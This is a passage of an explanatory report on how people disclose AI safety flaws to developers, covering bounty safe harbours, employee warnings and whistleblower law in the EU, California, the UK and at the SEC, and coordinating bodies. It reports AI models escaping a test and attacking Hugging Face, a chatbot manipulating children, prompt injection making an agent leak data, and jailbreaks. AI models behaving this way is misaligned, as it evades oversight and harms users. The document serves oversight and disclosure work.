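### Safe harbours

Piao and colleagues found safe harbours, which are promises not to sue good-faith researchers, in 67% of policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't.

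OpenAI's promise covers research on model issues, including jailbreaks, even though its security bounty doesn't pay for them. Anthropic's promise is less certain to cover such work, as the pharmacist's case showed. Anthropic's terms also exclude anyone who lives in a country under US sanctions.

A sender can lose the protection through her wording. Anthropic requires reports to be unconditional and free of threats, and OpenAI denies safe harbour to people who use threats or other tactics to force a response. "Answer by 1 July or I will publish" could look like such a tactic. The Tern notice is in a better position because its sender gives the full description first and asks only for an answer. Anthropic asks reporters to include any plans for publication. It would be safer still to announce the planned date without attaching a condition, and offer to discuss it. Publishing on that date without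 Anthropic's written agreement would still break its guidelines.

A safe harbour also binds only the company that gives it. Google says it cannot authorise tests of systems run by its vendors or partners, even if those systems carry Google's brand. Someone who tests an AI agent connected to another company's e-mail service needs to follow that company's rules too. A developer also cannot stop a public prosecutor from bringing charges. Anthropic promises to keep the names of people who submit reports confidential unless the law requires disclosure.

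Researchers also risk losing their accounts. Anthropic's safe harbour covers legal action and doesn't mention accounts. Google advises researchers to use a separate test account because it can't guarantee that it will restore one its systems disable during testing. It also helps to save a dated copy of the policy relied on, since Anthropic reserves the right to change its terms at any time, although it judges each report under the version in force when the report was made.

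### Duplicates, invalid reports and the surge of 2026

Developers have reasons for being slow and selective. Several people often report the same flaw, and Anthropic pays only the first whose report its staff can fully reproduce. It also warns that it will probably close some reports as duplicates because it is already working to fix the underlying problem. A reporter who correctly identifies a flaw may therefore receive only a notice that the report is a duplicate. Duplicates are particularly hard to identify among jailbreaks. Google cites the difficulty of deciding whether two differently worded prompts are the same jailbreak as one reason for excluding jailbreaks from its reward programme.

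Most reports don't lead to a fix. In the first year that Google paid for reports of bugs in generative AI products, it received over 140, and about one in six led a product team to make a change. The rate across its wider reward programme was similar. The remaining reports still took up staff time, although some may have been duplicates or real problems that Google chose to tolerate.

AI models have made it much easier to write a plausible report. Google's open-source reward programme stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities on 1 October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026), Google made the decision because it was getting many more machine-generated reports, most of them invalid. Google gave no count and promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

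Other evidence on volume is patchy. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed their bug bounty in January after a run of machine-written reports. ITPro's *Google pauses open source bug bounty scheme over AI slop submissions* (2026) puts the run at seven reports in sixteen hours, which is a lot for a small team but little evidence of the volume at a company of Google's size. Intel has also suspended its bounty, but Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* notes that the company hasn't confirmed that machine-written reports were the reason.

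The number of real flaws found has also risen. According to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026), Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its products in March 2026 and 966 in September, as companies used new AI models to search for them. These figures count fixes rather than reports received, and Microsoft may have found many of the flaws itself. Still, they suggest that security teams have more real flaws to fix while also having more invalid reports to read.

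Companies have responded by asking more of the sender. Anthropic requires a working demonstration of every vulnerability and may close false or theoretical reports written by AI as "Not Applicable". Two of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied ask whether the reporter used AI. Someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up a notice should check every sentence against her own evidence, because staff who have read many invented reports may stop reading at the first wrong detail.

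It isn't clear how much any of this affects notices about AI safety. Google's pause covers code flaws in its open-source projects, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* reports that flaws closely linked to Google's AI products go to the separate AI programme. A safety mailbox may receive just as many messages, or it may receive a few a day.

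## Warnings from employees and the laws that set a time for answering

Employees seldom need a developer's public mailbox because they can write to a manager, an internal reporting system, the legal department or the board. They often write about things that no outsider could test. Some laws also set a deadline for the company to answer them. Three cases from 2023 to 2026 show how companies answered such warnings, and "ignored" does not describe any of them very well.

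### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

In late 2023 Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, found a way around some of the safeguards in DALL·E 3, an OpenAI image generator that also powers Microsoft's Copilot Designer. In January 2024 GeekWire published the dates of his first reports. *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024), his letter to a committee of Microsoft's board, gives the later dates.

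| Date | Recipient | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2023 | His managers, then Microsoft's internal system for security incidents | Case closed the same day, with advice to try OpenAI's website |
| 9 December | OpenAI, through its website | None to Jones |
| 14 December | OpenAI's board, in a public post on LinkedIn | Microsoft's legal department told him, through his manager, to delete the post |
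| 30 January 2024 | Two US senators, a congressman and Washington State's attorney general | Both companies told the press that his technique did not work; Jones later met Senate staff |
| 14 February | Colleagues and senior leaders, on an internal forum | Over 70,000 views, but Copilot Designer stayed available |
| 6 March | The board committee and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency | The FTC confirmed receipt; Microsoft answered through the press |

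In the first reply, the employee who closed the case refused the report, explaining that the system monitors for threats to Microsoft's own network and accounts and that the reported flaw didn't seem to affect either. The employee addressed where the report belonged, but not whether the flaw was real.

OpenAI told GeekWire that it had investigated as soon as it received the report and had confirmed that the technique did not bypass its safety systems. OpenAI could therefore have sent Jones its finding, but he had heard nothing from the company when he wrote to the senators, 52 days after he filled in its form. (Microsoft also passed his feedback to OpenAI, on a date that neither company gave, so OpenAI may have meant that copy.) Jones submitted the form on a Saturday and published his letter to the board the following Thursday morning, so "No response by 14 December" is accurate but covers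 only three full working days.

The companies' denials dealt with the December technique, but by March Jones was mainly complaining that Copilot Designer sometimes answered the prompt "car accident" with a sexualised picture of a woman. This can happen without anyone bypassing a safeguard, so a finding that the safeguards held doesn't address the complaint. Microsoft's statement on 6 March didn't address it either. O'Brien (2024) reported in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* that the company thanked Jones for his effort and said it had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels" to him.

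Jones had used those channels and described them to the board committee. Mail to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI went to five employees. Senders got no tracking number, and he knew of no target time for a reply. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him the office did not forward reports about the product to the product team. If that is right, his reports could have stayed with people who had no power to fix anything, without anyone deciding to reject them.

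Two days after the March letters, Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts Jones complained about, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). The tool now refused to draw teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles, an example he had raised on the internal forum in February. It still produced images of violent car crashes. In a statement quoted by Windows Central, Microsoft attributed the changes to continuous monitoring and adjustment. The timing suggests that the letters or the press coverage prompted them, but Microsoft didn't confirm this.

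The clearest non-response in the case came from the legal department. Jones deleted his LinkedIn post because his manager promised that an e-mail with the legal justification would follow. He asked for it repeatedly over the next month, but it had not come by 30 January. The named recipient, promised reply and several reminders make this much better evidence of a non-response than five days without an answer to a web form.

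### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

The exit agreement that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign in 2024 barred former OpenAI employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox, the news site that broke the story, as saying that even acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it. Anyone who signed would probably have violated it by publishing a list of the warnings that management had left unanswered.

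Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision that allowed it. Within days, Gizmodo reported that documents leaked to Vox bore the signatures of Altman and other executives. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) gives 23 May 2024 as the date OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled vested equity and would not do so. OpenAI also released them from their promises not to criticise it, except, NBC Los Angeles reports, where it had also agreed not to criticise the employee.

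Twelve days later came *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the open letter from thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All four of the current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to commit to four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no loss of vested pay as a punishment for it;
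- a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- freedom to raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as trade secrets stay protected;
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the last request, the signatories accept that employees should first use a company's anonymous process once an adequate one exists. They don't propose how long an employee should wait before treating the process as having failed, so a company could dispute almost any date the employee chose.

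OpenAI gave a partial answer that neither accepted nor rejected the four requests. A spokeswoman said that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* adds that OpenAI pointed to question sessions with its board, office hours with its leaders and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline partly meets the second request, but OpenAI describes it as a line to its own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams, after which some issues may go to a committee of the board. It does not involve regulators or independent organisations.

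The letter also gave OpenAI little to investigate. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories offered few details. Kokotajlo's only specific allegation in the accompanying New York Times article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain the vagueness, which is plausible. But the letter was still a request for better channels, so the fact that OpenAI's reply didn't address a particular hazard doesn't show how the company treats reports of hazards.

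In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of investments, about their complaint that the company's confidentiality agreements were illegally restrictive. OpenAI responded that its policy protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. Charles Grassley, a Republican senator, then took up the complaint in a letter to Altman dated 1 August. Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had rewritten the agreements, how many employees had sought permission to give information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced, and he requested answers by 15 August. Because a letter from a single senator isn't a subpoena, OpenAI faced political pressure to meet the deadline but had no legal duty to do so.

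OpenAI has since put more of its procedure in writing. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* has separate sections on AI safety concerns and on how the company addresses them. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive such policy among frontier AI companies. AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in the industry, had sent OpenAI detailed criticism of the 2024 version, so it was partly judging changes it had asked for.

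### The e-mails about monitoring at OpenAI

Two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives because they were worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Some months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The New York Times saw the e-mails and reported on them after the attack. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reprints the article in full.

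Despite the headline, the executives wrote back. They told the employees that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. In a register of notices, this counts as a refusal with reasons. It may be worse for OpenAI than silence, because it indicates that the executives understood the request and put the release date first, whereas an unanswered e-mail might never have been read.

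The employees also told the Times that OpenAI added no security protocols afterwards, and that over several months executives had dismissed other questions or acted on them too slowly. The article doesn't date those exchanges, so outsiders can't check how long the executives took to act. The article also doesn't show whether better monitoring would have stopped the attack. The warning looks well founded because the attack involved the same weakness, but the executives may have received many other warnings about problems that never occurred.

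Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, answered that the company takes every report seriously and has internal channels for safety issues. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some of its development. In the remarks the article quotes, he didn't dispute the e-mails.

Five people told Reuters that other employees had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). One concern was that anybody with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many unrelated projects. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work, including model weights, elsewhere under strict controls. According to one of Reuters' sources, an executive reassigned a quarter of the production engineers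 to security infrastructure in August 2026. If so, the reassignment came nearly four years after the earliest warnings, although competition, new threats and the Hugging Face attack probably influenced it more than the original complaints did.

### Time limits under the EU directive

The EU Whistleblower Directive (Directive (EU) 2019/1937) would have given employees like these a deadline to hold the company to. It requires companies with 50 or more workers to run an internal reporting channel. Under Article 9, the company must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. If it sends no acknowledgement, the three months run from the end of the seven days.

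Article 5 defines feedback as information on the action the company plans or has taken and the grounds for it. An automated message would meet the first deadline but not the second. If the company is still deciding what to do, the directive's recitals say it should tell the employee so and explain what further feedback to expect. A holding letter at three months may therefore be enough if it contains some information of this kind.

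An employee can also report to a public authority without telling the company first. Under Article 11 the authority has the same seven days to acknowledge her report, unless she asks it not to or an acknowledgement could expose her identity. It has three months to give feedback, or six in duly justified cases.

Article 15 requires that someone who then goes public must first have reported to an authority, either directly or after an internal report, and that the recipients took no "appropriate action" within their time limits. Otherwise the directive doesn't protect them under this route. An internal report alone is never enough, however long the company stays silent. The test is whether the recipients took appropriate action, so a missing reply is only evidence that they didn't. If a company fixes the problem and never writes back, it has broken its duty to give feedback, but the employee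 can't rely on its silence to justify publishing. An authority that replies but does nothing more may well fail the test.

She can skip these steps and publish immediately, with protection under Article 15, if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. Article 15 also protects her if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or has little prospect of success, for example because someone may destroy the evidence. Many people who worry about advanced AI would argue that their concern meets the first test, but a court would probably want more than a general argument about the technology. An employee who misjudges this loses her protection after the information is already public.

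Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems and the companies that supply them, extended the directive to reports of infringements of the Act from 2 August 2026. Before then, an employee with a concern about AI had to fit it into another field that the directive covers, such as product safety, consumer protection or personal data.

She still needs a breach to report. The AI Act's duties start on different dates, so she should check that the relevant one already applies. A company that breaks its own voluntary safety framework hasn't necessarily broken the Act. The directive helps her a little, because it counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach and covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to happen. If she turns out to be wrong, it still protects her as long as she had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when she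 reported it.

### A timeline from first report to publication

Suppose an engineer works for a European company with 300 staff that makes a companion chatbot. She has seen test results in which the chatbot persuades lonely children to stay up most of the night talking to it. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age in a way likely to cause significant harm, and she believes the chatbot breaks this ban. She reports it through the company's internal channel on 1 September 2026 and receives no reply.

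| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | Internal report |
| 8 September | Last day for the company's acknowledgement |
| 8 December | Last day for the company's feedback |
| 9 December | She reports to the national authority |
| 16 December | The authority acknowledges her report on the last permitted day |
| 16 March 2027 | Last day for the authority's feedback |
| 17 March 2027 | First day on which publication could be protected |
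| 17 June 2027 | The same, if the authority has good reason to take six months |

That is 197 days at best. Had she gone to the authority on 1 September, the first possible day would have been 9 December 2026, or 9 March 2027 with the longer period. Reporting to both on the same day gives the same dates and still lets the company fix the fault early, so an employee who trusts neither to answer has good reason to report to both at once. Article 11 doesn't specify when the authority's three months begin, so the table takes the cautious reading and counts them from the acknowledgement.

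Even once 17 March arrives, the directive protects her for publishing only if she still has reasonable grounds to believe her account and neither the company nor the authority has taken appropriate action. If she learns in February that the company has limited children's sessions at night, she has to consider whether that deals with the breach. She should also publish only what she reasonably believes is necessary to reveal the breach, which might include the test results on children but not the rest of the company's research. She relies on the national law that carries out the directive in her country, and that law may give more protection than the directive requires, so she should read it or pay a lawyer to.

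### California's monthly updates

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the closest American equivalent for AI companies. Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* names it and the EU's AI Act as laws that specifically require protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 covers far fewer people than the directive, because a "covered employee" must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These are a short list of grave events, and the same list governs public reports to California's Office of Emergency Services. The definition probably includes an engineer who evaluates dangerous capabilities but not a salesperson who overhears the results.

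SB 53 protects what a covered employee tells the state attorney general, a federal authority, her superiors or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. The law does not include journalists or the public among the recipients.

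Large developers, defined as those with yearly revenue above $500 million, must also provide an anonymous internal reporting process. Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code requires the company to give each person who uses it a monthly update on the status of the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report. To update an anonymous employee, the company needs a system that lets the employee receive messages, such as one that uses a case number and password. An employee who sends an anonymous letter with no way to reply can't receive the updates.

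SB 53's interval of one month is shorter than the EU's three, and the duty repeats, so an employee can record each update that fails to arrive. But SB 53 sets no deadline for the investigation, and a company could send "still under review" every month for a year. Missing updates don't make it lawful for the employee to publish, but they give her something definite to report to the attorney general, because each update had a due date.

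SB 53 was already in force in 2026 when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. If the two employees who complained about monitoring had covered jobs and feared a catastrophic risk, the law would have protected them from retaliation for e-mailing their superiors. The monthly updates are part of the anonymous reporting process, though, so an ordinary e-mail to an executive probably doesn't trigger them. An employee who e-mails an executive and also wants the updates could file the same text through the anonymous channel, but the matching texts would reveal who she is.

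The law would not have helped Jones. He worked for a company in Washington State, and sexualised pictures fall far short of the law's threshold of fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

### Going wider in Britain

Under Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, an employment tribunal considers whether it was reasonable for the worker to take a concern further, and a missing response is one factor it weighs. British law has no equivalent of the EU's seven-day and three-month deadlines.

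The worker's information must first fall within a statutory list of wrongdoing. The list includes danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no one has broken a law, so it could cover many AI hazards, although the government is still consulting on this point. A worker can make a protected disclosure to her employer or, if she has somewhat stronger grounds, to a regulator the government has prescribed for the subject.

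Section 43G covers disclosures to anyone else, including a newspaper or an independent researcher. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, and she must not be acting for personal gain. One of three further conditions must hold: she reasonably expects her employer to punish her for disclosing the information to it or to the regulator; no prescribed regulator exists and she reasonably expects the employer to hide or destroy the evidence; or she has already disclosed substantially the same information to the employer or regulator. The disclosure must also be reasonable in the circumstances.

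If the worker has already reported the concern, the tribunal has to consider any action that the recipient took or "might reasonably be expected to have taken". This test would apply to the contractor who believed that nobody reviewed her client's monitoring alerts at weekends, if British law treats her as a worker. If she writes to the client on 1 June and tells a newspaper on 4 June, the client could fairly argue that nobody can check a month of logs in three days. If she writes in June, sends a reminder in July and goes to the newspaper in September, her position is much better, especially if the gap in monitoring continues. The tribunal would also look at whom she told, how serious the failure was, and whether she followed any reporting procedure that the client had authorised.

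Section 43H relaxes the requirement for an earlier report when the failure is exceptionally serious. As with the EU's exception for imminent danger, the employee finds out only after making the disclosure whether the tribunal agrees with her.

### The SEC's 120 days

The 120-day period in two SEC rules is a deadline or a waiting period for the employee, though people sometimes mistake it for a deadline by which the company must answer.

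The SEC pays whistleblowers who gave it original information between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. While an employee waits for her company to answer an internal report, someone else may file first. Under Rule 21F-4(b)(7), if she goes to the SEC within 120 days of the internal report, the SEC treats her information as if it had received it on the day she told the company. After an internal report on 1 September 2026, she would have until 30 December. If she waits for a reply into January, she may lose priority to someone who filed before her.

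The other rule applies to people whose job is to deal with such reports, such as directors, officers, compliance staff and internal auditors. They normally can't claim an award for information they learned in that role until 120 days after they gave it to the company's audit committee, its chief legal or compliance officer, or their supervisor. This gives the company time to act before its own investigators can profit from reporting outside the company. They don't have to wait if they reasonably believe that disclosure is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation.

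Neither rule requires the company to answer anyone. An employee who reports internally may also be exposed to retaliation for longer than she expects. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, the statute behind the award programme, protects only people who have reported to the SEC. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report fraud internally, mainly at companies with publicly traded securities.

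All of this depends on a possible breach of securities law, and a model giving dangerous advice isn't one. But a company may well be breaching securities law if it tells investors that it monitors every test while its executives know that it doesn't.

Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies whether or not the person wants an award. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 to settle SEC charges over separation agreements that required departing staff to give up any whistleblower award. So OpenAI's private ownership would not by itself have defeated the 2024 complaint about its agreements.

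### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The United States has no federal statute specifically about AI whistleblowers. Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. By early November, 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. LegisLetter's page on the bill, *S. 1792*, listed no further action as of 5 June 2026.

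The bill would protect workers who take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own superiors. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double the lost pay. The bill covers two kinds of concern. An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI technology, for instance by theft. The early complaints at OpenAI about access to code would fit this definition almost exactly. An "AI violation" includes breaches of federal law and any failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

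This last part would address the complaint of the "Right to Warn" signatories that the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The bill sets no deadline for a reply, but if an employee described a specific danger and the company did nothing, that inaction could be the subject of a protected report, and the employee's dated notice would be part of the evidence.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, conclude that the bill already does most of what strong legislation should. They want it amended because it could fail to protect evaluators contracted to test frontier models, or employees who report breaches of state AI law. The second gap matters because much of the relevant American law, including SB 53, is state law. An employee who told Congress that her company had skipped its monthly updates might be unprotected if the company had broken no federal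 law and the danger behind her original concern was considered too vague to qualify.

### What a confidentiality agreement can forbid

Most employees encounter these laws through a contract that seems to forbid any disclosure. A company may lawfully stop its staff from giving journalists, competitors or outside researchers its source code, customer data or unpublished training methods. OpenAI distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which its confidentiality agreements still prohibit for current and former employees, subject to their right to make protected disclosures.

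The laws above override such contracts within their own scope. SB 53 forbids AI developers to adopt contracts that prevent the disclosures it protects. In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act makes an agreement void to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. Article 24 of the EU directive prevents employees from signing away their rights under the directive. A report or publication that meets the directive's conditions doesn't count as unlawful disclosure of a trade secret.

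The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives a narrower immunity (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)). Nobody is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers documents filed under seal in a court case.

To report a suspected breach of SB 53, an employee could therefore send her company's monitoring logs in confidence to a state attorney general or show them to her lawyer. The immunity would not apply if she sent the same logs to a university researcher, even one who understood them better, or if the danger she reported broke no law. It also doesn't excuse her if she obtained the logs through unlawful access to a computer. This leaves a considerable gap for AI safety, because she often can't safely send the technical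 details of a warning to the people best able to assess it.

Employers must mention this immunity in contracts that deal with confidential information, including those with contractors and consultants. A company that leaves it out can still sue under the federal act, but it can't recover punitive damages or its legal fees from that employee. A sender can check her own contract for this notice.

An unenforceable clause can still keep people quiet. Grassley argues for his bill on the grounds that restrictive agreements deter current and former employees from making disclosures. An employee with $2 million in equity at stake is unlikely to want to test in court which parts of her contract are void, and publication may also bring a defamation claim. When she can choose what to include, she can often avoid the question by leaving out confidential details. The contractor's notice about weekend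 alerts needed only the title and date of the confidential log, because the company that received it already had the log.

### People without these protections

The EU directive covers the most people, but it still requires that the person learned of the breach in a work-related context. It covers self-employed contractors, trainees, volunteers, job applicants and suppliers' staff, so it should cover an evaluator whom a developer hires to test a model. It doesn't cover the pharmacist who tests chatbots in her spare time, or an academic who studies a public product with no working relationship with its maker. British law mainly covers workers, and SB 53 mainly covers a small group of employees.

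Anyone, including people outside the company, can send the SEC a tip about a securities violation, and the trade-secret immunity applies to any individual. But few users know of a securities violation, and few outside researchers hold a trade secret. They mostly want somebody at the company to read and answer their report, and these statutes set no deadline for that.

In September 2026 Patrick Wardle and his colleagues at the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy non-profit, reported a bug that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. He told the New York Times that their submission to OpenAI's bounty programme stalled until he contacted the company's chief information security officer and friends who worked there, all of whom responded. OpenAI then fixed the bug and paid the group $500. A researcher without friends at OpenAI would have had to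 wait or find someone else to press the company.

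## Independent researchers, coordinating bodies and publication deadlines

Patrick Wardle got his answer because he knew people at OpenAI. A sender who knows nobody there can turn to a third party, such as an independent researcher, a coordinator or a public database of AI failures.

### What a third party can add

In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, e-mailed the safety address of Elon Musk's company xAI to report a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request. He attached screenshots, including a redacted one showing step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) also report that they have had to contact people they knew on the relevant teams to get their findings noticed.

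An introduction from someone the company trusts can therefore get a notice read, but it may not achieve much more. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. Even so, he finds that developers dispute how severe the problems he reports are, set their own timetables for fixing them, and don't guarantee that they will act.

Reproducing the fault can help more than an introduction. Suppose the Tern Assistant user has heard nothing by 1 July and asks an independent researcher to repeat his test. If she gets 7 unwanted invitations in 20 attempts, the combined result is 13 in 40, and the 95% confidence interval narrows from 15–52% to about 20–48%. The gain in precision is modest, but the company can no longer blame one user's settings. A result of 0 in 20 would also be useful. If the true rate were 30%, a test would give that result only about once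 in 1,250 times, so either the company has quietly fixed the fault or something about the user's account causes it.

Sometimes the third party finds that the sender is mistaken. Russ Cooper, who ran the security mailing list NTBugtraq, told Government Technology that supposedly new discoveries often turned out to be old ones, and that some people had misread their own test results. It is better for the sender to learn this from a researcher before publication. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee propose an independent panel for disputes between a sender and a developer.

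A third party may also be able to tell several developers at once. Lauren McIlvenny of CERT/CC's parent institute told Carnegie Mellon University that someone who finds a problem in one system usually doesn't check whether other vendors' products share it. A confidentiality agreement can hinder such reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether people in OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed bounties may tell a second developer about a jailbreak that also works on that developer's model. Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks that enable cyberattacks requires no such agreement and expressly allows reports to other vendors. CERT/CC advises people to consider the legal effect of a non-disclosure agreement before reporting anything.

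### Researchers who owe no reply

An independent researcher has no duty to answer a stranger's e-mail. She may get dozens of them, know little about the product, or have a contract with the developer that stops her from discussing it. Testing the concern may also put her account at risk, because asking a model for harmful output breaches developers' usage policies. Her silence doesn't show that an expert has considered the concern and rejected it, and a sender should record it separately from the developer's silence.

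An independent researcher is more likely to answer a small request. "Could you run this prompt 20 times in a new account and tell me how often it sends the invitation?" takes her a few minutes, whereas "please look into this" could take a week. If the fault could help an attacker, the sender should describe it in general terms and ask whether she wants the details before sending a working jailbreak.

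CERT/CC, by contrast, publishes an intake procedure and a timetable, so a sender can tell when it is late.

### CERT/CC step by step

CERT/CC handles vulnerabilities, so it would probably decline the pharmacist's report about the dangerous dose, which involves no attacker. It is much more likely to take the other fault imagined for her chatbot, in which hidden text on a web page makes the browsing agent leak a user's prescriptions. Suppose the developer has not answered her about that fault either. CERT/CC describes a procedure that would run roughly like this:

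| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 May | She submits the report through CERT/CC's form |
| 6 May | CERT/CC accepts it and first tries to contact the developer |
| Early to mid-June | CERT/CC shares a draft advisory with her and the developer, one to two weeks before publication |
| Before 20 June | With still no reply, it tries to alert companies that build on the model and sends the developer a reminder |
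| 20 June | CERT/CC publishes the advisory, 45 days after the first attempt at contact |

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* counts the 45 days from the initial report instead, which would bring publication forward to 15 June. The difference rarely matters, because CERT/CC tries to forward reports quickly and will negotiate dates, but she should ask which day it counts from.

CERT/CC may turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or its staff are short of time, in which case it encourages the finder to keep trying the vendor. If it accepts, it makes the final decisions about how it coordinates the case and what it publishes, but the finder can publish separately at any time. It gives the vendor the finder's name and contact details unless the finder asks it not to. Before publication it may also share the information with other vendors, outside experts, its sponsors and operators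 of critical infrastructure, so it may not suit a sender who wants only the developer to know.

CERT/CC's advisories, called Vulnerability Notes, list the vendors it contacted. Each entry usually gives the date of notification and a status of affected, not affected or unknown. If a vendor has not answered, CERT/CC normally enters "unknown" and notes that it has received no statement. This is close to the wording recommended for the pharmacist, and it leaves open whether the product is vulnerable. If CERT/CC can confirm the flaw itself, it may list the vendor as affected even without a reply. CERT/CC also publishes statements from vendors that dispute the finding, and promises not to withhold a statement merely because it disagrees with the vendor.

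In 2023 Carnegie Mellon set up an AI security incident response team, which concentrates on systems that defence and national security organisations use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* reports what the team's leaders concluded after about six months. They told a conference in 2024 that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities and that existing security processes are mature enough to build on. But they also said that the flaws occur throughout a system, that its complexity makes them harder to sort and diagnose, and that good tools for finding them did not yet exist. These were early impressions, without case counts or response times.

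CERT/CC also lists limited instrumentation, an analyst's restricted ability to put measuring tools inside a system, among the obstacles to analysing vulnerabilities. This is a serious limit for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because an outside analyst can repeat the prompt but cannot see which layer of the product failed.

CERT/CC has handled flaws in AI models themselves, rather than in the software around them. In April 2025 it published a note on two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several large developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Those companies' security programmes might well have refused the same report as out of scope.

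### Incident databases and government institutes

According to Longpre and colleagues, the AI Incident Database accepts reports of hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents involving any company's system, including anonymous reports. Two years earlier, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) described it as covering only tangible harms from AI systems in use, not anticipated risks or near misses. The database may have broadened since, or its form may accept more than its editors usually publish. Most entries are based on published accounts, so someone who has told only the developer may have to make the problem public before the editors can do much with it.

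Longpre and colleagues found no process at the database for passing reports to other organisations. A sender can't rely on the database's editors to follow up with the developer, reproduce the fault or decide who is right. An entry gives her a dated public record that later researchers can find.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor draws mainly on news articles, which software finds and sorts. It is useful for counting press reports, but it does not pick up a private e-mail about a fault that has hurt nobody. The OECD has separately designed a reporting framework that governments and other bodies can adopt. Neither the monitor nor the framework gives the OECD power to make a company answer.

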